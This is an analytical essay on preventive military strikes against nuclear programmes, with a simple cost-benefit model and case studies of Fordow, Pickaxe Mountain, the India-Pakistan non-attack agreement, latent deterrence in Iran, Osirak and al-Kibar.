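Threats also put pressure on the state that makes them to strike soon, because a government that expects air raids will move its nuclear programme underground. This lowers d, the share of the loss from a bomb that a strike would avert. A strike is worthwhile only when q × d × L is greater than C, where q is the chance of a bomb, L is the loss from a bomb and C is the attacker's loss from striking. Suppose q is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 20. While d is 0.5, a strike averts an expected loss of 25, so the attacker comes out 5 ahead. If the target moves its centrifuges under a mountain and d falls to 0.3, a strike averts only 15 and leaves the attacker 5 behind. The attacker has to act before d drops below 0.4 or give up the idea.

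The attacker may also get better intelligence by waiting before it decides. Suppose that after a year it would know for certain whether a bomb was coming, and that no bomb could be finished in the meantime. Half the time it would learn that there was nothing to attack, and half the time it would strike with q equal to 1. If d stayed at 0.5, that strike would bring a net gain of 30, so waiting would be worth 15 on average, three times as much as striking today.

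If d fell to 0.3 during the year, the later strike would leave the attacker only 10 better off, and waiting would be worth 5, the same as striking today. If d fell any further, the attacker would do better to strike at once, even though the evidence is no better than a coin toss. Digging can therefore provoke the attack it is meant to defeat. Half of the attacks made under these conditions would hit a state that was never going to get a bomb.

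Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, made this argument in 2011 and 2012, when Iran was installing centrifuges at Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. He warned that the Iranian programme was entering a "zone of immunity", where its depth and spread would put it beyond the reach of an Israeli attack. Fuhrmann quotes Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu as saying in the same period that "none of us can afford to wait much longer".

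Israel waited 13 years. The zone of immunity depended on whose bombs would be used, and the United States had a much heavier one, the GBU-57, which weighs over 13 tonnes and was designed for buried targets. President Barack Obama could therefore give sanctions and negotiations more time than Barak thought Israel had. In June 2025 American bombers dropped the GBU-57 on Fordow. Barak may have been right about what Israel could do alone, but he also used his warning to press other governments to impose tougher sanctions, so it can't be taken purely as a military estimate.

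The same argument returned in 2026 over Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, a site near the Natanz enrichment plant. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, Iran announced that it would build at the mountain. Ynet's *Deeper, larger and more fortified* (2026) reports that the facility is at least 80 metres underground and may be out of reach of even the most powerful bunker-busting bombs. According to Cook's *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat* (2026), the United States did not attack the site in June 2025 or in the campaign that began in February 2026.

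Nobody outside Iran seems sure what Pickaxe Mountain contains. Israel believes that Iran has stored advanced centrifuges and part of its enriched uranium there, according to *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026). *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026) reports that when President Donald Trump was asked in July whether Iran had moved centrifuges in, he said "They may have, we don't have it on record", and added that centrifuges would mean nothing without uranium. He also promised to hit the area "pretty soon".

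*Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026), an Israeli analysis published that month, says an attack would need proof of nuclear activity, fresh American stocks of bunker-busting bombs and planning accurate to within metres. The first is a reason to wait for a better estimate of q. The other two would raise d, which shows that a shrinking opportunity to strike can sometimes be recovered. By September a Pentagon agency was hurrying to test munitions that might go deeper than the GBU-57, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026).

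Iran kept digging at Pickaxe Mountain, where Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building work in 2026 than at any earlier time. Iran's foreign ministry called reports of activity at the site baseless, according to Ammon News' *Iran says reports about activity in Pickaxe Mountain are baseless* (2026). Iranian state television instead said the site was beyond the reach of available weapons, in PressTV's *US-Israeli war machine cannot destroy Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). The ministry was trying to persuade Washington that q is low, while the broadcaster was trying to persuade it that d is low. Trump had his own reasons to sound confident when he said in November that the job could be done "in an hour".

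At the end of November, Trump was still threatening to strike. Cedar News' *Trump floats strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reported that he had not committed to it because he wanted to give Tehran another chance to change course. More than four months of threats had neither stopped the construction nor led to a strike. That is some evidence against a simple now-or-never rule, though the two countries were already at war, and the United States could keep bombing other targets while it decided.

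### An ally that will not wait

Fordow also shows how two allies can face different deadlines. If Israel loses the ability to strike successfully before the United States does, it has to decide whether to trust the United States to act later. An American president may sincerely promise to act, but he or his successor could still decide not to.

In the example above, Israel gains 5 by striking now and loses its chance if it waits. A later American strike might avert as much harm but cause Israel losses of only 10, because Iran would aim some of its retaliation at the United States. Israel would then gain 15, so it should attack now only if it thinks the chance of an American strike is below one in three. If the United States says it hopes to avoid war, it may therefore calm Iran but make an Israeli strike more likely.

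Israel has been refused help before. Fuhrmann records that in 1977 it approached Iran, then ruled by the Shah, about a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear sites, but Iran was not interested. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor by itself four years later. In 2007 it asked President George W. Bush to bomb a Syrian reactor, and when he declined, it did so itself within months. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African enrichment plant in the 1970s, and Libya looked for partners to raid Dimona after the Osirak attack, but both gave up when they found no partner. In these few cases, a refusal led to a strike only when the state that had asked for help could carry out the attack alone.

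An ally may also strike to bring its partner into the war. Suppose the partner is far away and would lose only 30 from the enemy's bomb, so with q and d at 0.5, a strike gains it 7.5. If striking also brings losses of 20, the partner stays out. But suppose 15 of those 20 come from retaliation, and the enemy will retaliate against the partner anyway once the ally has attacked. Joining then adds only 5 to the partner's losses, less than the 7.5 it gains, so it has a reason to join.

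The events of June 2025 fit this pattern. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June without the bombs it needed for Fordow, and the United States joined on 22 June with those bombs. This does not prove that Israel planned it that way, since Israeli leaders may have thought the attack worthwhile even if the Americans stayed out. Marco Rubio's explanation for the timing of the 2026 attack, since retracted, is the most direct statement of this logic by an official. In both years the two governments were planning together, which makes it hard to say which one was drawing in the other.

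### The Kahuta scare and the 1988 agreement

India and Pakistan have tried to deal with these dangers by treaty. In the early 1980s Pakistan was enriching uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad and within easy reach of Indian aircraft. Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981 suggested that India might do the same. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) says Pakistan received reports from several sources that India might bomb its nuclear sites, either alone or with help from Israel or from Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

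The reports had some basis. Fuhrmann writes that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to attack Kahuta, which India hoped to carry out jointly with Israel, but dropped it at the last minute. At a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to an attack by bombing nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In 1984 President Zia-ul-Haq said that an attack would lead to a wider war. By then each government had reason to treat the other's air exercises as a possible raid, as in Schelling's warning model.

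In December 1985 Zia and Rajiv Gandhi, who had succeeded his mother, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Mehmood says the scare began to ease with this promise. But Fuhrmann writes that Rajiv Gandhi pursued a joint attack on Kahuta with Israel in 1986 and 1987. If Fuhrmann's dates are right, the spoken promise did not end the planning, and Pakistan was wise to want a written agreement.

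Diplomats from India and Pakistan took three rounds of talks to produce the agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contacts about how the agreement was working. India thought the clause unnecessary and feared that Pakistan would use it to bring in mutual inspections, so Pakistan dropped the request. Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's new prime minister, signed the agreement on 31 December 1988, and it came into force in January 1991.

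The agreement requires each country to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. Neither may encourage or take part in such an action, even indirectly, so India could not lawfully help Israel bomb Kahuta. The agreement protects reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories and stores of radioactive material, at both civilian and military sites.

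On 1 January each year, India and Pakistan exchange lists giving the latitude and longitude of every site that the agreement covers. Diplomats hand over the lists at the same time in New Delhi and Islamabad, and neither government publishes them. Mehmood presumes that both armed forces then enter the coordinates into their weapons and war plans as places not to hit. He also argues that commanders would need permission from their political leaders to attack a listed site, which would slow any decision to attack.

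Toby Dalton, a specialist in nuclear policy, considers the exchange largely symbolic because satellites can now find most nuclear sites and both countries have nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Other critics worry that the lists would help a country planning a surprise attack. These objections conflict, because a list that reveals nothing new can't help an attacker much. Mehmood's better argument is that the agreement gives each government some reason to believe that aircraft crossing the border are not on their way to a reactor. In Schelling's terms, the agreement may keep both sides' fears below the tipping point, even if it doesn't remove them.

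The agreement has outlasted several crises. India and Pakistan exchanged lists in January 2025, fought from 7 to 10 May that year, and exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026, although relations were still "under deep freeze", according to Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026). News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that the 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row.

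The fighting was a harder test of the agreement. Rumours spread that Indian missiles had hit Kirana Hills, long associated with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the IAEA said no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation. India did hit the Nur Khan air base, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The agreement's definition of a nuclear installation does not mention air bases or command posts, but an attack on either could make a government fear for its weapons at least as much as a raid on a reactor would.

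The agreement has other gaps. It does not mention cyberattacks, which Mehmood proposes banning in a separate agreement. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2017) suggested adding large dams. Nobody checks whether the lists are complete, so either country can leave out a secret plant, though it then has no assurance that the other will spare it. Schelling saw a deeper problem with such promises. Neither side can observe the orders the other has given its forces, so it may discover a broken promise only when the war begins. In May 1998, almost ten years after the signing, Pakistan still warned of massive retaliation if anyone attacked its nuclear installations.

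The agreement also did not limit what went on inside the protected sites. American officials had hoped in 1986 that the two countries would later renounce making and testing nuclear weapons, but both tested them in 1998. India could accept an agreement protecting Kahuta because it had largely given up on destroying the plant, since doing so would have exposed its own reactors to attack. Israel has no comparable reason to promise not to attack Fordow or Pickaxe Mountain, because it wants to end Iran's enrichment programme.

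## Does being close to a bomb deter an attack or invite one?

Iran had no treaty to protect its nuclear sites, but some of its leaders thought its nuclear capability would deter an attack. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) quotes the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as saying in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the nuclear fuel cycle, its neighbours would see that attacking it was "foolhardy". A rival may want to strike a threshold state before it is too late, but the threshold state can warn that it would build a bomb only if attacked.

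### Threatening with a bomb that does not exist

The idea that being able to build a bomb could deter an attack goes back to a 1984 disarmament proposal by the American writer Jonathan Schell. He suggested that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them, so that any aggressor would expect nuclear retaliation eventually. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, called such a capability "at best a shaky deterrent". He expected states to rush to rearm in a crisis, fearing that their rivals would do so first. Waltz was writing about a world in which every nuclear power had disarmed, so his argument does not settle whether one state can gain safety by stopping just short of a bomb while its enemies keep theirs.

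Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, takes up that case and finds three ways deterrence might work. In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens only to build the bomb. A Yugoslav general made this threat in 1977, warning that an attack would force his country to start making nuclear weapons. In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb during the war and then use it. In deterrence by doubt, the enemy cannot be sure that the state doesn't already have one. In the early 1990s, for example, the CIA estimated a 50-50 chance that North Korea had one or two bombs.

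In 1991, the possibility that Iraq had a nuclear device did not deter the American-led coalition from launching a ground war to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, though its commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, had worried beforehand that Iraq might have one. Iraq had begun a crash programme in August 1990 and hoped to have a weapon by the following April, but the coalition won the ground war before the end of February.

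The Iraqi case shows the main weakness of all these threats, that the punishment comes late. The attacker may win the war or destroy the programme first. A state that carries out its threat and builds a bomb can also expect sanctions and may lose its allies. And a government that talks about building a bomb may frighten its enemies into attacking.

Fuhrmann argues that a latent state can reduce these problems under three conditions. It must have a known ability to make fissile material, so that the punishment would come fairly soon. The stakes must be high enough to make its threat believable. Its programme must not be clearly aimed at producing a weapon. He considers this last condition essential for deterrence by proliferation, because an enemy that expects the state to build a bomb anyway gains nothing by holding back.

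A small change to the earlier rule for when a strike is worthwhile makes this clearer. Let a be the chance of a bomb after a strike, including the chance that the strike provokes the other side into building one. As before, q is the chance of a bomb if nobody attacks, L is the loss from a bomb, and C is the cost of striking. The attacker gains only if (q − a) × L is greater than C.

Suppose L is 100, C is 20 and the attacker puts q at 0.4. If a strike would cut the chance of a bomb to 0.1, it would avert an expected loss of 30, for a net gain of 10. If the target would respond by building as fast as it could, so that a is also 0.4, a strike would avert nothing and the attacker should not strike. If the attacker instead puts q at 0.8, the same threat would not deter it, because a strike would avert an expected loss of 40, for a net gain of 20.

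Moving closer to a bomb raises *a*, which helps the threatened state, but it usually raises *q* as well. The political scientist Tristan Volpe therefore thinks leverage works best in a middle range, where a state can produce fissile material but cannot yet turn it into a weapon. A less advanced state cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb, while others will not believe a more advanced state's promise to refrain. Volpe was mainly studying how latent states extract concessions. Fuhrmann replies that being technically closer is better for deterrence, but he agrees that the state has to convince others of its restraint.

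### What the statistics can settle

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs, known as nuclear latency, between 1939 and 2012. Only 10 of them built bombs. The paper reported "preliminary evidence" that other states were less likely to start military disputes with a latent state. Mehta and Whitlark (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They also predicted that the enrichment capacity that the 2015 nuclear deal left Iran was more likely to harm the country's security than to improve it.

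One reason for the disagreement may be that latent states are unusual to begin with. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, found that states acquire enrichment or reprocessing plants largely because of alliances, long rivalries and economic capacity, and seldom because they need the energy. A state with a long-standing rival is likely to face threats whatever it builds, which makes latency look dangerous, while the American protection of Japan and West Germany makes it look safer than it is. There are also few cases. According to Sverre Lodgaard's summary of Fuhrmann's later data, 13 countries only ever made laboratory quantities of fissile material, and 10 could make enough for at least one bomb but did not arm.

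Fuhrmann separated programmes by their aims. In a talk on his book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), he described a comparison of rival states from 1946 to 2010 that used their United Nations votes to measure how far their foreign policies agreed. When one rival gained enrichment or reprocessing technology without racing for a bomb, agreement rose by 8 to 12 percent over at least the next six years, but it fell by 10 to 32 percent when that rival was racing for one. He also found that states with restrained programmes faced fewer crises, while those racing for a bomb ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

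This method compares the same rivals before and after one of them gained the technology, which partly solves the problem of unusual states. But voting at the UN is very different from deciding to bomb. Fuhrmann could also use histories and released documents to classify each programme, while governments deciding whether to attack had to guess.

### Iran gains some leverage

The war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 was the first major conflict in the region since Iran had become a threshold state, able to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. Iran's other deterrents were its missiles and drones and the armed groups it supported, above all Hezbollah in Lebanon. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Brewer (2026) traces how Iran tried to use its nuclear capability from October 2023 until June 2025. Brewer, a former director for counterproliferation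 at the US National Security Council, draws on public statements, intelligence assessments and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials.

At first the capability seemed to help. In November 2023 and again in March 2024, the United States persuaded its European partners not to censure Iran at the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency. Western diplomats said it feared Iran would respond by expanding its programme. Right after the November meeting, Iran resumed faster production of uranium enriched to 60 percent. In January 2024 the head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, was asked on television whether it was time to build the bomb. He answered that Iran had already achieved deterrence without one.

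The United States was also slow to hit back at Iran's allies. They attacked its forces 19 times in ten days before it first retaliated, and more than 170 times in total by early February 2024. Brewer thinks fear of Iranian nuclear expansion contributed to this patience. The evidence is weaker here than for the IAEA votes, because Washington also wanted to stop the war from spreading and needed time to move forces into the region. On 28 January, a militia attack killed three American service members. American aircraft struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria a few days later, and Iran made its allies there pause their attacks. Iran's nuclear capability had not changed, but the deaths had made it harder for President Joe Biden to do nothing.

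Iran made its threat explicit in the spring. On 1 April Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Damascus, and on 13 April Iran launched more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, its first direct attack on the country. While Iran waited for Israel's response, the Revolutionary Guards officer responsible for defending its nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could lead Iran to rethink its nuclear doctrine. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had long said that Islam forbade nuclear weapons, so the warning was taken as a threat to build them. In May Kamal Kharrazi, one of Khamenei's advisers, said Iran would have "no choice" but to change its doctrine if its existence were in danger.

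Israel's limited reply on 19 April destroyed air-defence equipment that protected a nuclear site but did not hit the site itself, and Iranian officials may have concluded that their threat had worked. But the exchange also showed that many Iranian missiles failed to launch and that Israel and its partners could shoot down most of the rest.

### The threat loses its force

In June 2024 the Europeans decided to censure Iran with or without American support, and Washington went along. In July Israel killed the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Tehran. In September it killed Hezbollah's leader and most of its commanders and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. Iran fired around 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October and did little damage. On 26 October Israel destroyed Iran's best air defences and machinery for making missile fuel.

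Iran's leaders mostly kept quiet in October between their own attack and the Israeli reply, when they could have been expected to repeat the nuclear threat if they still trusted it. The nearest thing to a threat from inside the government was a call by 39 of the 290 members of parliament for a change of defence doctrine. When a reporter asked the head of the nuclear programme about leaving the NPT, he stressed that it would take many steps and a long time. Kharrazi repeated his warning in early November, but by then Iran was putting more effort into diplomacy. Brewer infers that Tehran had come to see open threats as more likely to provoke an attack than prevent one. The election of a more moderate president, Masoud Pezeshkian, in July may also have contributed.

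In private, Iran was moving the other way. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence saw Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, metallurgical research and work with conventional explosives that could be useful for a weapon. In July 2024, US intelligence agencies dropped a regular statement from their reports that Iran was not doing the key work needed for "a testable nuclear device". They still did not believe that Khamenei had decided to build a bomb, and American officials described the research as a way to build one faster if he ever did. By early 2025, Iranian scientists were reportedly looking into a cruder device that they could finish sooner.

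This research made sense as a response to the problem of delayed punishment, because a threat to build a bomb deters more if the bomb would take less time to build. But Iran did the work in secret, so it could deter an attack only if foreign spies found it, and they would then inevitably ask whether Iran had decided to go further. Israel later cited the research among its reasons for attacking on 13 June 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said then that Iran could have a bomb in a year, or "within a few months".

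### Why three conditions were not enough

Brewer judges that Iran met all of Fuhrmann's conditions. It could make fissile material, the stakes were as high as at any time since the Iran-Iraq War, and neither American nor Israeli intelligence thought Khamenei had ordered a weapon. Under those conditions deterrence should have had a good chance of working, but it failed.

Fuhrmann had seen a problem with the last condition in April 2025, two months before the attack. He wrote that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build the bomb, and that this belief ruled out deterrence by proliferation. On this reading, deterrence depends on the attacker's opinion of the programme. That is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any attack can be taken as evidence that the attacker was not reassured. It also means a state will find the condition hardest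 to meet with its worst enemy, which it most needs to deter, because that enemy is the least likely to believe in its restraint.

Fuhrmann thought Iran might still achieve deterrence by delayed attack or by doubt, if it could persuade its enemies that enough of the programme would survive a first strike. He had argued in his book that states with working enrichment plants are hard to disarm, because their facilities are scattered and their scientists can rebuild. Much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent survived the bombing. Israel attacked despite this risk, probably because it doubted that Iran would get the chance to use what was left. Israeli agents knew the programme well, and Israeli aircraft could return. Iran had also said at various times that an attack on its soil, or even a threat to its nuclear sites, might lead it to build the bomb. Israel had attacked Iranian soil and threatened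 the nuclear sites in 2024, and Iran had not built a bomb in response.

In the notation above, Iran's research raised q, Israel's intelligence and command of the air lowered a, and the defeat of Hezbollah and the weakness of Iran's missiles lowered C. Suppose q rose from 0.4 to 0.6, a fell from 0.4 to 0.2 and C fell from 20 to 10. An attack that would have left Israel 20 points worse off would now leave it 30 points better off. Only 20 points of that 50-point change come from Iran's nuclear progress, and the rest come from its military weakness. These numbers are invented, but they show how hard it is to say what latency itself did.

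Brewer concludes that "more nuclear capability correlated with less security" for Iran. The correlation is real, but Iran was also losing its allies, air defences and much of its missile industry in the same months. Israel had separate reasons to destroy Hezbollah, which was firing rockets into its territory. A threshold state with strong conventional forces might have done better. Brewer attributes the failure to military weakness combined with a programme that was both alarming and exposed.

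Latency may also have deterred an attack in October 2024, when Israel considered bombing the enrichment plants but left them alone. Brewer credits Washington, which urged Israel to spare nuclear and oil sites and supplied weapons Israel depended on. His best evidence is that the sites were no longer safe under President Donald Trump, who was willing to let Israel attack. This is persuasive evidence that Washington restrained Israel, but it doesn't explain why the Biden administration wanted the sites spared. Brewer says the administration may have feared, among other things, that Iran would leave the NPT or build a bomb. If that fear influenced the decision, Iran's capability did protect the plants for a time, by deterring the country that could restrain Israel. The comparison between the two presidents is also imperfect, because by June 2025 Iran had lost its best air defences and its weapons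 research had gone further.

One failure does not refute Fuhrmann's general claim, because he expected the benefits of latency to be small and unreliable and never said that the three conditions guarantee success. Narang and Vaddi (2025) point out in *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* that hedging had earlier helped Iran win relief from sanctions in the 2015 deal. The years from 2023 to 2025 are stronger evidence against the more confident claim that being able to build a bomb is nearly as good as having one.

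### Following North Korea

Narang and Vaddi fear that, after the war of June 2025, other governments may decide to finish a bomb as soon as they can rather than count on diplomacy. Those governments can see that Iran stopped at the threshold of a bomb and was attacked, while North Korea kept going and now has a growing arsenal and partners in Beijing and Moscow. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), Brewer said he was confident that no country would see Iran as a successful model.

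Other governments will not necessarily copy North Korea. Levite and Dalton expect some to decide that only finished weapons will protect them, and others to decide that even approaching the threshold is too risky. Interest in the nuclear option is spreading among American allies. Poland's president has called for a security strategy based on "nuclear potential", and many South Korean politicians want their country to acquire latency.

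The technology alone would take most of these countries many years. According to Fuhrmann, only seven of the 18 states that have tried to develop enrichment centrifuges succeeded. Those seven needed an average of ten years to build a first demonstration plant and fifteen to build a large one, and Iran took 21. Poland has no enrichment or reprocessing, and South Korea has worked only on a laboratory scale. A rich industrial country might go much faster if it made the bomb its first priority, but an effort of that size would be hard to hide. The United States knew about Fordow for three years before revealing it in 2009.

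North Korea was also unusually hard to attack because its artillery could reach Seoul, which helps explain why the United States held back in 1994. Iran hoped Hezbollah's rockets would protect it similarly, but Israel destroyed most of them. A government without such a deterrent would be more exposed to attack during the years it takes to build a bomb.

Kim's predecessors did not rush to build the bomb, either. More than a decade passed between the CIA's 50-50 estimate and North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. Meanwhile, the North Koreans negotiated, stalled and practised latent deterrence themselves. They once handed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a jar containing plutonium and told his group that it had now seen their deterrent. North Korea's record therefore supports prolonged hedging behind a strong conventional threat at least as well as it supports a quick dash.

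American allies have a further reason to hesitate, because they could lose American protection if they pursue a bomb. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the US ambassador wanted to make clear to Seoul that the whole security relationship was at stake, and South Korea gave up the purchase. This pressure works only while Washington objects to its allies getting a bomb, and Trump has in the past spoken favourably of Japan getting one.

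The countries that could build a bomb fastest have shown little sign of wanting one. Fuhrmann wrote *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026) after both wars with Iran, and still named Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as the states best placed to benefit from latency, since all three can make fissile material and few people suspect them of building a bomb. A newcomer with hostile neighbours would be much worse placed, because it would probably spend its first years with one or two unfinished sites, like those Israel bombed in Iraq and Syria.

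## What has bombing nuclear programmes achieved?

Israeli aircraft destroyed both of those reactors, and neither Iraq nor Syria rebuilt. Yet ten years after the Iraqi raid, Iraq was closer to a bomb than it had been in 1981, while Syria seems to have given up. Physical damage is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack worked, which also depends on how hard the government works on a bomb afterwards and how much of that work inspectors can see.

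A government can cancel out the delay from an air raid by speeding up its nuclear programme. Suppose a programme is eight years from a bomb at its present pace, and a raid destroys two years' worth of work. At the same pace, the bomb would now take ten years. If the government responds by working 50 percent faster, it needs only six years and eight months, so it gets the bomb 16 months earlier than it would have without the raid. In this example, any increase in pace above 25 percent more than makes up for the damage.

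### Osirak

Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor was about as successful, in physical terms, as an air strike can be. Osirak was a 40-megawatt research reactor that French companies were building at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israeli jets wrecked it on 7 June 1981, before it started operating. France discussed replacing it but never did.

Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the Osiraq reactor was. Political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that it was poorly suited to making plutonium. Iraq would have had to place natural uranium around the core and then remove it while French technicians were on site and IAEA inspectors were visiting. Israeli planners assumed that Iraq would find a way to do this or expel the foreigners once it was ready.

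Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the Osirak raid. Its scientists were drifting towards a weapons option without a firm order or an organisation to carry it out. In response to the raid, Saddam Hussein approved a secret programme and released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, who later led it, from detention.

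Jafar's teams gave up on reactors and turned to enriching uranium. Their main method used large magnets to bend beams of uranium atoms, so the lighter atoms curved more sharply and landed in a separate collector. The United States had used this method in the Second World War, then dropped it as wasteful. But Iraq could build much of the equipment itself and house it in buildings that did not look like nuclear plants from the air. Some of the research took place at Tuwaitha, where inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel without learning what was happening in other buildings.

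Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had defected, gave the same figures on American television in 2003. The figures warrant some caution because other Iraqis accused Hamza of exaggerating, and because the larger figures cover a decade in which Iraq had other reasons to want a bomb. It had been at war with Iran since September 1980, and Iranian aircraft had bombed Osirak that month. But even if the true growth was a small fraction of what Hamza described, it was far more than the 25 percent in the example above.

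Defenders of the raid reply that it closed Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb and left it with a slower one. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees, describing the enrichment programme as grossly inefficient. By 1991 it had still not produced enough material for a bomb. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli commander responsible for the raid and said it had made the American task in 1991 much easier.

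Bombing the reactor removed one way for Iraq to make new weapons material, but it left intact about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium fuel that France had already delivered. That fuel stayed in Iraq under safeguards. When Saddam ordered the crash programme of August 1990, his scientists planned to make a weapon from this fuel and some Soviet-supplied fuel.

The Gulf War also showed how little the attackers knew about Iraq's nuclear programme by then. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the target list contained two nuclear sites when the bombing began in January 1991. After the war, inspectors found more than 20 sites that had been involved in the programme. The survey concluded that the bombing had done little more than inconvenience Iraq's nuclear plans. Iraq had just lost the war, and the programme ended because the ceasefire let inspectors go almost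 anywhere in the country.

Osirak therefore looks like a success judged from 1982 and close to a failure judged from 1990. Whether the raid helped overall depends on what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. If he would have ordered a bomb during the war with Iran, the raid probably set him back several years. If the drift that Braut-Hegghammer describes would have continued, Israel helped to create the programme it feared. Iraq never got a bomb, largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost, which the Israeli planners could not have counted on.

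### Al-Kibar

Israel's bombing of al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates, was more successful. The reactor there resembled the one at Yongbyon that had produced the plutonium for North Korea's bomb, and American officials said North Koreans had helped build it. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007, apparently shortly before it could start running. Syria cleared away the rubble and put up another building on the site.

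Nobody has found evidence that Syria expanded its nuclear programme after the raid, probably mainly because it had little to build on. Syria depended on North Korea for the reactor design and much of the expertise, whereas Iraq in 1981 had oil money and several hundred trained people of its own. A country that imports a reactor almost whole cannot easily switch to centrifuges after losing it.

It is also unclear how much of a weapons programme Syria had beyond the reactor. American intelligence was very confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for separating plutonium and no work on a warhead. President George W. Bush gave this as a reason for refusing to bomb the site. If Syria had no such plant or warhead work, it had much less to continue in secret after the reactor was destroyed.

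Israel's silence may have helped, because President Bashar al-Assad did not have to explain to his public why he had failed to retaliate, and so was under less pressure to prove himself with a new project. From 2011 he was fighting a civil war and lacked the money and the control of territory to build another reactor. The Islamic State group later held the area around al-Kibar, and Israeli officials have cited this as proof that the raid was wise. They have a point, but this benefit came from luck as well as foresight, since nobody in 2007 was planning for the Islamic State.

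Inspectors learned less from al-Kibar than from most nuclear sites. They visited once, in June 2008, and found processed uranium particles. Syria then refused further access, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Such a reactor would have needed roughly 50 tonnes of natural uranium fuel, which nobody has publicly accounted for. This matters less than if the fuel were enriched, because natural uranium can't be turned into bomb material without a reactor or an enrichment plant.

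Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann reviewed the wider record in *Attacking the Atom* (2011) and concluded that strikes can delay a programme directly, by destroying plants, and indirectly, by making foreign suppliers more reluctant to help. Both effects appear in Iraq, where France did not replace the destroyed reactor. But Kreps and Fuhrmann doubted that the conditions behind past successes would hold for Iran, whose programme had many sites and relied much less on foreign help. Their study covers too few peacetime strikes to give a reliable estimate of the average delay.

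### Iran in June 2025

Iran had 22 declared nuclear facilities in 2025. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the attacks of 13 to 24 June affected seven that had held nuclear material. Three were enrichment plants, one at Fordow and two at Natanz. The other four, at Isfahan, converted uranium from one chemical form to another or made it into reactor fuel. The attackers also damaged an unfinished reactor at Khondab and a nearby plant that produced heavy water, which this type of reactor uses to slow neutrons.

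American officials soon disagreed in public about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's programme. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, put the delay at a few months. On 2 July the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years, and probably closer to two. President Donald Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

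These estimates partly measure different things. Grossi was talking about restarting a few chains of centrifuges, which is much less than rebuilding the programme. CIA director John Ratcliffe stressed the loss of the plant at Isfahan that could turn uranium into metal, the form a bomb needs. Iran could have centrifuges running within months and still have no way to make a metal core for two years. The delay to the whole project depends on its slowest remaining step, and outsiders did not know whether Iran had spare equipment for that step elsewhere.

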